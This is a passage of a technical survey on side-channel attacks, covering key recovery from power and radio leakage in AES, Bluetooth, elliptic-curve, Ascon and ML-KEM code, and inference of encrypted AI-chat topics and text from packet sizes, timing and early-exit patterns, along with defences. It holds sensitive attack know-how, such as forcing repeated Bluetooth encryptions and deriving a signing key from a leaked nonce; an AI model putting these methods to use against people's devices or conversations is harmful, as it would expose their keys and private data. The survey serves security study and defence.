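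Guillaume and colleagues recovered nearly the whole key without deep learning. The same leak appears at several radio frequencies, each with its own noise, so they attacked two frequencies separately and averaged the scores. At 15 metres, the attack needed 410 traces at one frequency and 686 at the other to bring the correct key's rank down to about 2³², but only 136 when the two were combined. Each trace averaged 500 encryptions, so the combined attack still used 68,000 encryptions. At 30 metres, a record distance at the time, combining two frequencies halved the number of traces needed for a one-day search. More traces did not push the rank much below 2³², perhaps because these frequencies carry information about only some of the key's bits.

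In these experiments the attacker could make the victim encrypt the same data repeatedly. *BlueScream* (Ayoub, Cayre et al., 2024) tested whether an attack could work through the normal Bluetooth Low Energy protocol. When a clinic's wireless skin camera first pairs with the tablet that receives its photographs, for example, the two devices agree on a long-term key. For each later connection, both compute a new session key by encrypting a random number with AES under the long-term key. They send the random number unencrypted, so an eavesdropper knows the plaintext of that encryption, which the attack on the substitution step requires.

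The attacker listens to one genuine connection and copies its unencrypted parameters, then poses as the tablet and connects to the camera thousands of times. Each attempt makes the camera encrypt a new number under the long-term key, and the attacker chooses protocol settings that keep the camera's radio transmitting during the encryption. The camera eventually rejects the attacker, but by then its radio has transmitted the side-channel leakage.

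With modified firmware that repeated the encryptions, Ayoub and colleagues recovered the full key from 1.2 metres away in an office. With unmodified firmware, they recovered it only from 10 centimetres away in a box that blocked outside radio noise, using 16,000 traces and an hour and a half of searching. When they tried the unmodified firmware in the office, 40,000 traces from 1.2 metres still left around 2⁶⁰ keys to try before reaching the correct one. That is about two million times as many as Guillaume and colleagues' desktop can try in a day, though an organization with a large computing cluster could probably do it. More traces would not have helped, because the model of the leak was too noisy.

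This attack used a statistical profile, not a neural network, so a better model might extract more from the same signal. Ayoub and colleagues also left open whether screaming channels could reveal keys from chips that run AES in a dedicated circuit. The Swedish university KTH lists a 2025 paper about such a circuit, *Screaming Channels Revisited: Encryption Key Recovery from AES-CCM Accelerator*, by Ji, Dubrova and Wang.

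### Elliptic-curve keys, Ascon and ML-KEM

**Elliptic-curve keys.** Devices use elliptic-curve keys to prove their identity and to agree on session keys. The basic operation multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number. A simple program goes through the number's bits one at a time, doubling the point for every bit and doing an addition only when the bit is 1. Doubling and addition look different in a trace, so an attacker may be able to read the key from a single recording.

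*Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) describes several attacks that recover keys from phones using power or electromagnetic measurements, all without deep learning. In 2012 Kenworthy and Rohatgi attacked elliptic-curve, RSA and AES keys on three mobile devices, in one case with a single trace from three metres away. In 2014 another team recovered elliptic-curve and RSA keys from Android's standard Java library, again with one trace. Shielding with a metal plate offered only modest protection against an attack on AES, raising the number of traces needed from 170 to 276.

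Modern libraries perform the same steps for every bit, so the attacker has to detect the data itself. Learned models can help with this. GPAM, a 2024 transformer for raw traces, predicted the random number that a device uses once in each elliptic-curve signature. This number is as valuable as the key. If h is the hash of the message, (r, s) is the signature, k is the random number and d is the private key, then

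d = (sk − h) / r (mod n)

where n is a public constant of the curve. Everything on the right except k is public, so a single leaked k gives the attacker the signing key.

**Ascon.** The US standards agency NIST chose Ascon for small devices that can't easily run AES. Ascon loads the key, a public number and a constant into five rows of 64 bits each, and its first substitution step works on columns of five bits. Each column contains two key bits, two bits of the public number and one bit of the constant. The attack on AES therefore also applies to Ascon, with four key candidates per column instead of 256 per byte. The attack isn't necessarily easier, because programs usually process 32 or 64 columns at once, so the power draw reflects all of them and the other columns act as noise for the one under attack. Ascon's substitution step is also simpler than the one in AES, so masking it takes fewer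 resources.

ML-KEM, also known as Kyber, lets two parties agree on a key in a way that should withstand quantum computers. NIST standardized it in August 2024. *Template and CPA Side Channel Attacks on the Kyber/ML-KEM Pair-Pointwise Multiplication* (Nkotto, 2025) cites traffic statistics showing that nearly half of encrypted web requests use post-quantum protection.

The secret key is a long list of numbers between 0 and 3,328. To open a ciphertext, the device multiplies pairs of these numbers, a₀ and a₁, by numbers b₀ and b₁ that it derives from the ciphertext:

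r₀ = a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ζ

r₁ = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀

Here ζ is a public constant, and all results are remainders after division by 3,329. The attacker can choose the ciphertexts, so they know b₀ and b₁. Setting b₁ to zero lets them test 3,329 values of one secret number instead of about 11 million pairs. The attack targets this multiplication in the same way that attacks on AES target the S-box.

In *The Hidden Risk of Side-Channel Attacks on Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of a cryptocurrency wallet maker, attacked unprotected code in this way with ordinary correlation analysis. In *Non-Profiled Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks on ML-KEM*, the laboratory tried deep learning without a copy of the victim's device. For each of the 3,329 candidates, it calculated the Hamming weight the product would have in each trace if that candidate were right, and trained a small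 network to predict these values. The network learns with the right candidate because the values match a real pattern, whereas a wrong candidate gives values that are close to random. This attack needed ten times as many traces as correlation analysis.

The learned method is only partly free of assumptions about how the chip leaks, though Ledger Donjon presents it as entirely free of them, because its labels were Hamming weights. The team also picked the moments to analyze with a statistic that requires knowing the secret.

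Ledger Donjon's *A Second-Order Side-Channel Attack on Masked Kyber768* attacks masked code without deep learning. The code splits each secret number s into a random s₀ and the remainder s₁ = s − s₀, and multiplies each by the ciphertext number separately. The secret could not be distinguished from noise at any single moment, so the team multiplied pairs of measurements, as in the one-bit example. They first tried to match the products against the Hamming weight of the unmasked result, but this failed, and they had to calculate, for every candidate, how the Hamming weights of the two shares should vary together across all possible masks.

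| Attack on ML-KEM | Deep learning | Code | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger Donjon, correlation | No | Unprotected, optimized | About 40 |
| Nkotto, templates | No | Unprotected, reference | At most 40 |
| Ledger Donjon, one network per candidate | Yes | Unprotected, reference | About 400 |
| Ledger Donjon, pairs of measurements | No | Masked | About 200 for one secret number |

Masking raised the number of traces needed only from about 40 to about 200, which suggests that the chip produces little noise. The 200 traces do not include the 100,000 runs the team recorded beforehand to find where each share leaks. A network trained on labelled traces could in principle learn how the shares combine without anyone deriving the formula, as networks have done for AES. Ledger Donjon plans to try its learned method on protected code. *Open EM Side-Channel Dataset for ML-KEM (Kyber) Implementations*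 (Magazin and Abdellatif, 2026) provides 200,000 traces for each of three versions of the code, including both shares of the masked one, so others can try this too.

An attacker may not need a probe, because many server processors have a built-in meter that reports their energy use to software. *A Remote Side-Channel Attack on Post-Quantum Key Encapsulation Mechanisms* used this meter, which updates about once a millisecond, to recover between 95% and 99.5% of a secret key. The manufacturer had already added random noise to the readings to prevent such attacks, but this lowered accuracy only from 91.1% to 90.7%. The operator of a rented server can normally read the meter, so the attack matters to the hospital that rents one.

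### What a stolen key opens

The damage from a recovered key depends on what the key protects and how long the device uses it, and a storage key is often the worst to lose. Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning Breaking the Hardware AES Core and Firmware Encryption* (2022) warned that someone with physical access to its ESP32 chip, which is common in smart-home devices, could recover the key that encrypts the chip's flash memory. The attack uses correlation analysis on tens of thousands of power traces, without deep learning. The chip stores the key in write-once fuses, so the owner can't replace it. On the clinic's camera, an attacker might use such a key to decrypt saved photographs and the weights of the model that analyzes them.

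A thief who has a device's long-term identity key can pose as the device. Whether the thief can also decrypt old sessions depends on whether the protocol has forward secrecy, which means that stealing a long-term key today doesn't expose sessions that ended before the theft. Bluetooth Low Energy lacks forward secrecy because its session key depends only on the long-term key and on numbers sent unencrypted. Ayoub and colleagues point out that an attacker who recovers the long-term key can decrypt past and future connections if they have recorded the traffic. With the skin camera's key, an eavesdropper could decrypt every photograph they had captured on its way to the tablet.

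Older Bluetooth has related weaknesses that don't require a side channel. *BLUFFS* (Antonioli, 2024) showed that an attacker between two devices can force them to repeatedly derive the same weak session key. The attacker can then read all the affected sessions after a single search for that key, which takes about 2⁵⁵ attempts on average.

TLS 1.3 normally provides forward secrecy. The medical app and the server create temporary keys for each connection and delete them afterwards, and the server's long-term key only signs the exchange to prove the server's identity. A thief who steals that key can impersonate the server to new patients, but can't decrypt last month's photographs.

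Temporary keys also limit how many measurements an attacker can collect. A TLS client normally uses an ML-KEM secret key to decapsulate one ciphertext and then discards it. The attacks in the table need between 40 and 400 traces under the same key, so they are a much greater threat to devices that keep an ML-KEM key for a long time than to ordinary web connections.

The AES key of a TLS connection gives an attacker more operations to measure. Encrypting a two-megabyte photograph takes about 125,000 AES operations under one key, more than many of the attacks above required. However, the input to each operation is a 16-byte block containing a counter, rather than part of the photograph, and twelve of its bytes depend on a secret value that TLS creates for the connection. The attacker therefore does not know most of the input bytes and needs a more complicated attack. They also have to measure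 the phone or server during the upload, because a recording of the encrypted traffic contains no power trace. A recovered key decrypts at most that one connection.

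## Recovering conversations from encrypted packet sizes and times

Power and radio attacks need a probe, a receiver near the device or access to the machine. An eavesdropper on the patient's Wi-Fi sees only the sizes and times of encrypted records. The eavesdropper can't recover the key from these, but they can still reveal what the patient and the medical app are discussing, because most services send an answer a few tokens at a time.

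### One sentence as a list of lengths

Suppose the patient mentions a rash and the app replies, "I need more details about your rash." Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, the study that introduced the token-length attack, use this sentence as their example. Language models usually store the space before a word as part of its token, so "need" counts as five characters. On DeepSeek's chatbot, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, measured 102 bytes of fixed overhead around each token. With that overhead the reply looks like this from outside:

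| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, including the space | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Bytes on the network | 103 | 107 | 107 | 110 | 108 | 107 | 107 | 103 |

The eavesdropper subtracts the 102 bytes of overhead from each packet's size to get the token lengths. They can learn the overhead by opening an account and looking at their own traffic. Some services put the whole answer so far into every message, so the eavesdropper subtracts each message's size from the next one's. Even the word "a" comes with a space and counts as two characters, so a one-character token in the middle of an answer is almost certainly a comma, full stop or similar mark. These tokens show roughly where the sentences end.

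If a random token had the right length one time in six, about one in 1.7 million eight-token sequences would fit this pattern. English has so many sentences that a great many would still fit. Weiss and colleagues count at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so "She has a ____ and a _____" has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions, even if an eavesdropper knows all the other words.

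The attacker can use the lengths only to rule out sentences that don't produce them. The attacker then ranks the remaining sentences using the prior, which here is an idea of what an assistant is likely to say. Few of them are plausible openings for a medical assistant's reply. But "I need some details about your rash" has the same lengths as the real answer, and the choice between "some" and "more" depends entirely on the prior. If each word is one token, "It may be benign." and "It may be cancer." also share the lengths 2, 4, 3, 7, 1, so an attacker whose prior favours reassurance will read both as "benign".

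### Translating lengths into text

Weiss and colleagues treated the problem as translation. They added a new word for each possible token length to the vocabulary of T5, a language model designed for tasks such as translation. They trained one copy to turn the token lengths of an answer's first sentence into text, and a second copy to do the same for later sentences, using the reconstructed previous sentence as context. Training both copies on more than half a million GPT-4 answers to general questions took about twelve days on one graphics card. During an attack, each copy produces several candidates, and the attacker keeps the one with the highest probability under the model.

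The researchers scored each reconstruction by using a separate model to turn it and the original sentence into lists of numbers, then comparing the directions of the two lists. Sentences with identical meanings score 1. The researchers counted any score above 0.5 as a success because most of the 100 people they surveyed agreed that reconstructions above that level captured the content or topic of the original.

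| Part of the answer | Score above 0.5 | Score above 0.9 | Exact, character for character |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 53% | 27% | 13% |
| Whole answer | 38% | 9% | 1% |

The study's abstract reports the first-sentence figures as if they applied to whole responses. First sentences are easier to recover because assistants open with stock phrases, such as an offer to list some tips or a warning that they have no personal beliefs.

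A score of 0.5 is also a generous threshold. One original sentence said that alcohol can harm liver function, and its reconstruction, which said that alcohol can harm sleep patterns, scored 0.66. Another original was about foods that help with mental focus, and its reconstruction, about weight loss and inflammation, scored 0.53. The first reconstruction could still tell an employer that someone was asking about alcohol, but an insurer looking for a diagnosis would get the wrong one.

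The attack depends heavily on the attacker knowing how the victim's assistant writes. The success rate on first sentences fell to 28% for topics outside the training data, and to 5% when the attack model was trained on ordinary web text. On live traffic, it was 38% for ChatGPT in a browser and 41% for Microsoft's Copilot, even though the attack model had not been trained on Copilot's answers. These rates dropped to 36% and 30% respectively when the services were busy and grouped some tokens together. The rate fell to 17.7% for OpenAI's programming interface, which sent tokens in pairs.

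Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also hosts AI models, pointed out another weakness in the attack in 2024. Unlike an attacker with a candidate encryption key, the eavesdropper can't check a guess, and so can't tell whether a fluent paragraph is nearly perfect or has only the conjunctions right.

### Detecting a single topic

*Whisper Leak*, which McDonald and Bar Or published in November 2025, addresses the problem of determining whether a given conversation is about a chosen topic, which is simpler than recovering its text. A government that wants to know who is asking about a banned subject doesn't need the text.

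McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as the topic to detect. They wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. As background, they sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They added random spaces to every question so that the provider couldn't reuse a stored answer, and shuffled all the questions so that the classifier couldn't rely on the time of day. They saved the size and arrival time of every encrypted record. For each test, they held back 20 of the 100 versions, with all their repetitions, so that the classifier never trained on the wordings it was tested on.

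They compared three classifiers. LightGBM builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a sequence step by step. The third was a small language model trained on English, which they retrained with a new vocabulary where each "word" stood for a range of sizes or a range of times.

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. Loosening the classifier's threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and the area summarizes this trade-off across thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 100%. One that guesses at random scores the share of on-topic conversations in the data, which is 46% (10,000 of 21,716). McDonald and Bar Or give 50% as the random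 score, but several of their unsuccessful classifiers scored between 46.2% and 46.6%.

Seventeen of the 28 models had a best score above 97%. (The paper says that 17 exceeded 98%, but its detailed results show 13 at 98% or higher.) These seven cover the range:

| Model and provider | Estimated tokens per message | Sizes only | Times only | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 100.0% |
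| Qwen2.5 Plus, Alibaba | 4.4 | 99.0% | 67.4% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, Microsoft Azure | 1.0 | 93.2% | 81.8% | 93.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 55.3 | 81.6% | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| Nova Lite, Amazon | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

Sizes usually revealed more than times, though for Claude 3 Haiku the two were equally informative and complemented each other. Batching (sending several tokens in one message) doesn't explain the ranking on its own. Alibaba's service grouped more than four tokens per message and was still almost fully exposed, while Amazon's larger Nova model sent single tokens and reached only 77.5%. The serving system matters as well as the model, since GPT-4o mini scored differently at OpenAI and Azure.

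The test is also easier than the task would be in practice. The positive examples are all versions of one question, while the negative examples cover many topics. A classifier could do well by recognising the typical answer to that question, even if it couldn't tell money laundering from tax evasion or bank compliance. An eavesdropper on the medical app, where every question is medical, would have to tell one skin condition from another.

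### False alarms when the topic is rare

On-topic conversations make up almost half of this data. In real traffic they might be one in 10,000, and that changes what a classifier's alarms are worth. If r is recall and f is the share of background conversations that the classifier flags by mistake, then at 10,000 background conversations for each on-topic one,

precision = r / (r + 10,000 f)

An observer using a classifier with 10% recall and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand will get mostly false alarms when looking for a rare topic. If 100 of a million conversations are on the topic, the classifier will flag 10 of them and about 1,000 others, so only about 1% of its alarms will be correct.

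McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this ratio and reported 100% precision for 17 models at recalls of 5% to 20%. Microsoft, their employer, wrote in a blog post that nearly every flagged conversation would be on the topic. Both the paper and the post warn that the figures are projections from limited data, a caveat that deserves more weight than the reported precision.

The projections for other models rest on little data. A precision of 10.5% recurs at 50% recall, and 2.3% recurs at 10% recall. One false alarm among about 2,343 background conversations would produce both values, and 2,343 is a fifth of 11,716, the share of data that researchers commonly hold back for testing. A projected precision of 100% therefore very probably means no false alarms among some 2,300 conversations. For OpenAI's o1-mini, a single misjudged conversation lowers the projected precision from 100%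 at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall.

The false-alarm rate has to be tiny, and a small test with no false alarms is weak evidence that it is. If the true rate were 0.13%, a test with 2,343 background conversations would still produce no false alarms one time in twenty. At that rate and a recall of 10%, precision would be 0.8%. By the same reasoning, even a test on all 11,716 background conversations with no false alarms would only show that precision is at least about 4%. The real figure could be far higher, possibly close to 100%, but this test can't establish it. To show that even half the alarms are real at 10% recall, an evaluator would need to test about 300,000 background conversations and get no false alarms.

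McDonald and Bar Or collected a larger set for one model, GPT-4o on Azure, with 121,111 recordings and 9.4 background conversations for each on-topic one. All three classifiers kept improving as the training data grew, and the adapted language model improved the most. An attacker who collected more data would probably do better than the researchers did.

Watching the same person for longer also helps the attacker. Suppose one user in 10,000 regularly asks about the topic, and the classifier has 50% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. One alarm raises the odds that a user regularly asks about it from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 20. A second alarm from the same user raises them to about 25 to 1 in favor, if the errors are independent. That independence is doubtful, because someone who works in bank compliance might set off the same false alarm every day.

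### Apps that undo their supplier's padding

Providers responded to the token-length attack by adding random padding or grouping tokens, and in October 2025 Zhang and colleagues examined how much this helped. They sorted AI services into seven arrangements:

| Arrangement | Protection | Tested on | Correct topic | "Successful" reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official chatbot for an open model | None | DeepSeek's chatbot | 98.2% | 100% |
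| Programming interface for an open model | One to three tokens per packet | DeepSeek's interface | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Official chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Batching and padding | Not attacked | – | – |
| Programming interfaces of the same companies | About two tokens per packet | GPT-4o | 73.0% | 95.6% |
| Another company's chatbot on such an interface | Batching, up to the company's own server | A chatbot built on GPT | 92.0% | 100% |
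| Another company's chatbot behind a padding service | Padding, up to the company's own server | Simulation with Qwen3 | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Interface to a self-hosted open model | Several tokens per packet | Simulation with Qwen3 | 87.4% | 78.6% |

The percentages come from medical questions in which the model had to choose the most likely disease from a list. "Correct topic" is the share of conversations that a classifier assigned to the correct category out of ten.

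A chatbot built on another company's model can be exposed even when that company protects its own stream. The medical app probably buys its answers from a large provider rather than running its own language model. The provider sends a padded and batched stream to the app's server, which removes the padding, unpacks the tokens and sends them one at a time to the patient's phone through a standard web framework. The provider's protection covers the connection between the two data centres but not the connection to the phone, which runs over the café Wi-Fi. According to Zhang and colleagues, popular web frameworks had no support for padding, so each developer would have had to build it.

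Their attack tries to recover both the question and the answer. The attacker first uses the app as an ordinary customer and records thousands of conversations with their traces. A classifier picks the topic from the victim's trace, and a second model finds recorded conversations with similar traces. A language model on the attacker's machine then writes an answer in the style of these examples, using only tokens that fit the observed lengths. A reasoning model guesses several questions that might have produced this answer. The attacker submits each one to the app, keeps the one whose trace is most like the victim's, adds it to the collection and repeats the process up to three times. The researchers attacked 1,200 conversations, 100 for each of six arrangements in both medicine and law, and spent about $55 on queries.

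They report an average success rate of 95%, counting a reconstruction as a success if it is at least 50% similar to the original, a threshold they took from Weiss and colleagues. That threshold means much less here because the medical prompts all followed the same template and the answers followed a similar pattern. Before any reconstruction, the conversations the attacker looked up averaged a similarity of 0.86 to the victim's answer and 0.94 to the victim's question, so someone else's medical conversation, unaltered, would usually have counted as a success. For GPT-4o's interface, 95.6% of reconstructions counted as successes although the classifier found the right disease in only 73% of cases, so some of the successes were probably about the wrong disease.

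The improvement over the looked-up conversations is a better measure, and it varies widely. In the legal test, character-by-character similarity of the answers rose from 0.42 to between 0.49 and 0.94, depending on the arrangement, so the attack did recover wording from the encrypted stream. The medical answers improved less, from 0.32 to between 0.33 and 0.48 in five of the six arrangements and to 0.85 in the sixth. Medical questions barely improved, and in the GPT-4o test their similarity in meaning fell slightly, from 0.943 to 0.937. This attack has the most difficulty recovering the details that distinguish one patient from another.

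Topic identification held up better when Zhang and colleagues made the task harder by using 100 kinds of contract clause instead of ten, with some kinds far more common than others. The classifier was right 92% of the time for the chatbot built on GPT and 80% of the time for the GPT-4o interface. The test was still closed-world, and collecting the 80,000 examples cost about $1,000.

They also simulated padding strong enough to hide the sizes completely. With this padding, the classifier's accuracy on ten medical topics was 11% for GPT-4o's interface, about chance, but 73% for DeepSeek's chatbot. DeepSeek's servers predict several tokens at once and keep those that turn out to be right, and the number they keep depends on the text. The kept tokens arrive in a burst, so packet timing still reveals information about the text when padding hides the sizes.

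### Sixty thousand conversations with open models

These studies each collected their data differently, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published a common dataset in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026). It contains 60,000 conversations, from 10 open models that each answered 60 prompts 100 times. The prompts fall into six categories, such as summarization, code generation and mathematical reasoning. The researchers ran the models on their own server, which streamed answers without any of the defences that commercial providers use.

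The researchers computed 168 statistics from each trace and used them to train a random forest to identify a prompt's category. They trained it on 48 prompts and tested it on the other 12, so that it couldn't rely on memorized answers. Using only the server's replies, it was right 67.4% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. The abstract gives 76.7%, which the detailed results don't support. The classifier confused code and mathematics most often, probably because both lead to answers in many steps. With ten prompts in each category, the result is better evidence about these 60 prompts than about the categories in general. Accuracy also varied considerably between models.

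The user's request also leaks information. From its size alone, the random forest picked the right category 51.7% of the time. Requests for summaries include the text to be summarized, and their median size was 1,388 bytes, compared with 78 for mathematical questions. Padding the streamed answer doesn't hide the size of the request.

An eavesdropper can also use the same data to identify which model is answering. The random forest picked the correct model about 96% of the time among ten models and 92% of the time among twenty. The best clues were bursts, which are runs of packets in the same direction without a reply in between. Even two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base were easy to tell apart, because further training had changed how one of them writes. Identifying the model helps the eavesdropper because an attack like *NetEcho* needs examples from the model that the victim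 is using. But accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, and to 75.0% when they lowered the randomness setting for the model's output.

AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, produce more traffic, which gives an eavesdropper more evidence. Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and clinical reasoning. From the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model, the random forest identified the kind of task about 86% of the time. With only one agent's traffic, its accuracy was between 66% and 78%, depending on how the team was organized. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when a classifier trained on teams organized one way was tested on teams organized the other way. All the agents used the same small model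 on the researchers' own machine, so the results don't transfer directly to commercial services.

### Padding and batching since 2024

Weiss and colleagues reported the token-length leak to the affected companies in February 2024. Most acknowledged it and changed their systems within a month, though four, including Anthropic and Perplexity, had not replied after six weeks. Cloudflare added random-length text to each token in its own service in March. When Zhang and colleagues examined the official chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October 2025, all three grouped tokens and padded packets to several thousand bytes.

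McDonald and Bar Or began contacting providers in June 2025, and a second round of changes followed. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never answered. OpenAI added a field named "obfuscation" to each message, which holds a random number of meaningless characters. Microsoft copied it for Azure, and Mistral added a similar field named "p". OpenAI's field is on by default, but according to the documentation for one of its programming libraries, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, developers can switch it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI.

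Few measurements of these fixes exist. McDonald and Bar Or recorded new traffic from GPT-4o mini on Azure with and without the obfuscation field. With LightGBM as the classifier, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 97.5% without the field to 92.9% with it. That looks like a small gain for the defender, but Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical. The two can be consistent, because a classifier that scores in the low nineties can still produce mostly false alarms when the topic is rare. In the comparison of 28 models, the same Azure model scored 93.4% before the fix, and its projected precision at 10% recall was about 2% when the topic was one conversation in 10,000.

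The comparison is flawed, however, because LightGBM scored only 91.3% on this model without padding in the main experiment, lower than its score on the padded traffic in the later test. The two collections evidently differed in ways that matter as much as the padding. The test also covered only one model, one topic and one type of classifier, and the researchers did not publish the precision for rare topics, which would settle whether the risk is practical.

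They tested two other defences by altering recorded traffic. Grouping tokens in fives greatly weakened the attack on most models but lowered the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Inserting fake packets at random moments lowered that score from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically multiplied the traffic by two or three. Zhang and colleagues found that adding up to 20% fake packets lowered their topic classifier's score by only about two percentage points on average, and that the classifier failed consistently only when they doubled the number of packets.

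As of late 2026, the original token-length attack no longer works against the large providers. According to *SkillWatermark* (August 2026), a study of AI agent traffic, padding and batching have made it ineffective, and *NetEcho*-style reconstruction is viable only in fields with a structured vocabulary, such as medicine and law. It is unclear whether an eavesdropper can still identify topics on the official chatbots, because Weiss and colleagues attacked them before the fixes, McDonald and Bar Or recorded API traffic, Zhang and colleagues excluded the protected chatbots, and Pouryousef and colleagues ran their own server.

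The medical app is more vulnerable than the chatbots because its vocabulary is narrow, its users ask similar questions, and the model provider's padding ends at the app's server. The app's developers could pad the connection from there to the patient themselves, or send each answer in one piece, which would leave an eavesdropper with little more than the total length and the delay. Patients have fewer options. Microsoft advises people to avoid sensitive topics on networks they don't trust, to turn off streaming where a service allows it, and to use a VPN, which adds another layer of encryption to all of a device's traffic. A VPN hides from the café's network which service the patient is using, but it doesn't necessarily change the sizes and timing of the records, and the stream still travels between the VPN company's server and the app in its original form.

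## Inferring inputs from running time and message size that vary with the input

When a system sends an answer in one piece, an eavesdropper can still observe the answer's total length and the delay before it arrived. How much these reveal depends on how much the system's work varies between inputs.

In the simplest form of split inference, message length does not depend on what the photograph shows. Suppose the medical app shrinks every photograph to the same dimensions, and the layers on the phone turn each one into 128 grids of 28 × 28 one-byte numbers. The phone then sends 100,352 bytes of features whether the mole is benign or malignant, and TLS adds the same overhead each time. When the input is text, however, the phone sends one list of numbers per token, so an eavesdropper can estimate the length of the question from the size of the upload.

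Engineers often let running time and message size vary to save time, energy or bandwidth. A network can stop early on easy inputs, compress its features by varying amounts, or produce answers of varying length. An observer can then measure a running time or message size that depends on the input.

The same network can take different amounts of time to process different inputs. Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, found that running time can depend on the class of the input in ordinary deep-learning software, and closed the leak with an operation that always takes the same time. Object detectors finish by discarding duplicate detections, and the duration of this step also depends on the data, according to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026).

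### Early exits between a sensor and a server

An early exit is a small classifier attached to an intermediate layer. If the probability of its top answer exceeds a set threshold, such as 90%, the network stops and returns that answer. In a split network, the first exit usually sits on the sensor, which contacts the server only when no answer passes the threshold. *Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks* (Kannan, Feamster and Hoffmann, 2023) reports that a microcontroller used about 0.06 millijoules on an input that exited early and about 33 on one that continued, mostly for the radio.

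However, the network is more confident about some classes than others. Kannan and colleagues trained one to recognise spoken words, and its average confidence was 0.83 for "on" and 0.76 for "off". With one threshold for both, it exited early at very different rates:

| Predicted word | Exits early, sends nothing | Sends an encrypted message |
|---|---|---|
| "on" | 61.61% | 38.39% |
| "off" | 33.44% | 66.56% |

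Suppose the two words are equally common. After a silence, the probability of "on" is 0.6161 / (0.6161 + 0.3344), or 65%. After a message, the probability of "off" is 63%. An eavesdropper who guesses "on" after every silence and "off" after every message is right 64% of the time, without decrypting anything.

Consecutive sensor inputs also tend to have the same class. If ten in a row do, and the exits are otherwise independent, the eavesdropper can guess "on" whenever at least five of the ten exit early, which raises accuracy to 82%. The eavesdropper can easily count the missing messages because sensors usually measure on a schedule. If a device takes a measurement every second and four seconds pass between messages, it probably exited early three times.

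With more than two classes, a single threshold isn't enough. Kannan and colleagues trained an ensemble of 100 decision trees to guess the most common prediction in each block of ten inputs, at least eight of which shared a class. They tested ten tasks at 21 target exit rates and kept the worst result for each task. On average, the attack was 1.85 times as accurate as against a network that exits at random, where the attacker can do no better than guess. In some cases it recovered more than 80% of the predictions.

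Results varied widely around the average. For handwritten digits, accuracy rose only from 12% to 27%. On a food-quality task with two classes, the attack reached 100% accuracy, but the test set had 198 samples, enough for about 20 blocks. A system with a less revealing exit rate would also leak less than these worst cases.

The attacker doesn't need a copy of the victim's network. Kannan and colleagues trained a substitute on recordings of spoken digits and used its exit pattern to attack a network that reads handwritten digits. The attack was 20% accurate, against 13% for random exits, because some of the same digits were easy for both networks to classify. Across their tests of this kind, the attack averaged 1.56 times the accuracy of guessing.

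They also ran the whole attack on real hardware, using a microcontroller that encrypted its features with AES and sent them over Bluetooth. The eavesdropper worked out every exit decision from the packet times. In an activity-recognition task with only 50 blocks, it identified 52% of them, compared with 12% when the device exited at random.

### Two revised exit rules

The simplest fix is to make every input exit at the same point. Always exiting on the sensor loses accuracy, and always using the server uses the battery energy that early exits were meant to save. Random exits preserve the average energy saving and reveal nothing, but they send some easy inputs to the server and stop some hard ones early.

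Kannan and colleagues' first alternative, Per-Class Exiting, gives each class its own threshold, chosen so that every class exits at the same rate. It has no privacy guarantee because it is deterministic: the same input always produces the same decision. Even when the classes' exit rates are equal over thousands of inputs, they can be very unequal over the next ten. Suppose 90% of benign and 90% of malignant moles exit early overall, but a clinic photographs its difficult malignant cases one after another. The camera then sends an unbroken run of messages that an eavesdropper can learn to recognise.

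The researchers proved that this weakness affects any deterministic rule under which each class contains some inputs that exit and some that don't. Someone can always arrange the inputs so that each class produces its own pattern of messages and silences. When the researchers arranged pictures of clothing this way, the attack recovered every prediction. Balanced thresholds also fail when the data changes. On digits prepared slightly differently from the training data, a network with a target exit rate of 75% exited early for 97% of the ones and 55% of the sevens.

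The second rule, Confidence-Guided Randomness, makes a weighted random choice. If ρ is the target exit rate and α is a bias between 0 and 0.5, then

P(exit) = α + ρ(1 − α) if Per-Class Exiting would exit

P(exit) = ρ(1 − α) if it would continue

With ρ and α both at 0.5, the two probabilities are 75% and 25%. The probability always stays within that range, so one decision can shift the odds between two classes by at most a factor of three, whatever order the inputs arrive in. A deterministic rule has no such limit, because in a given situation it might let every input from one class exit and none from another.

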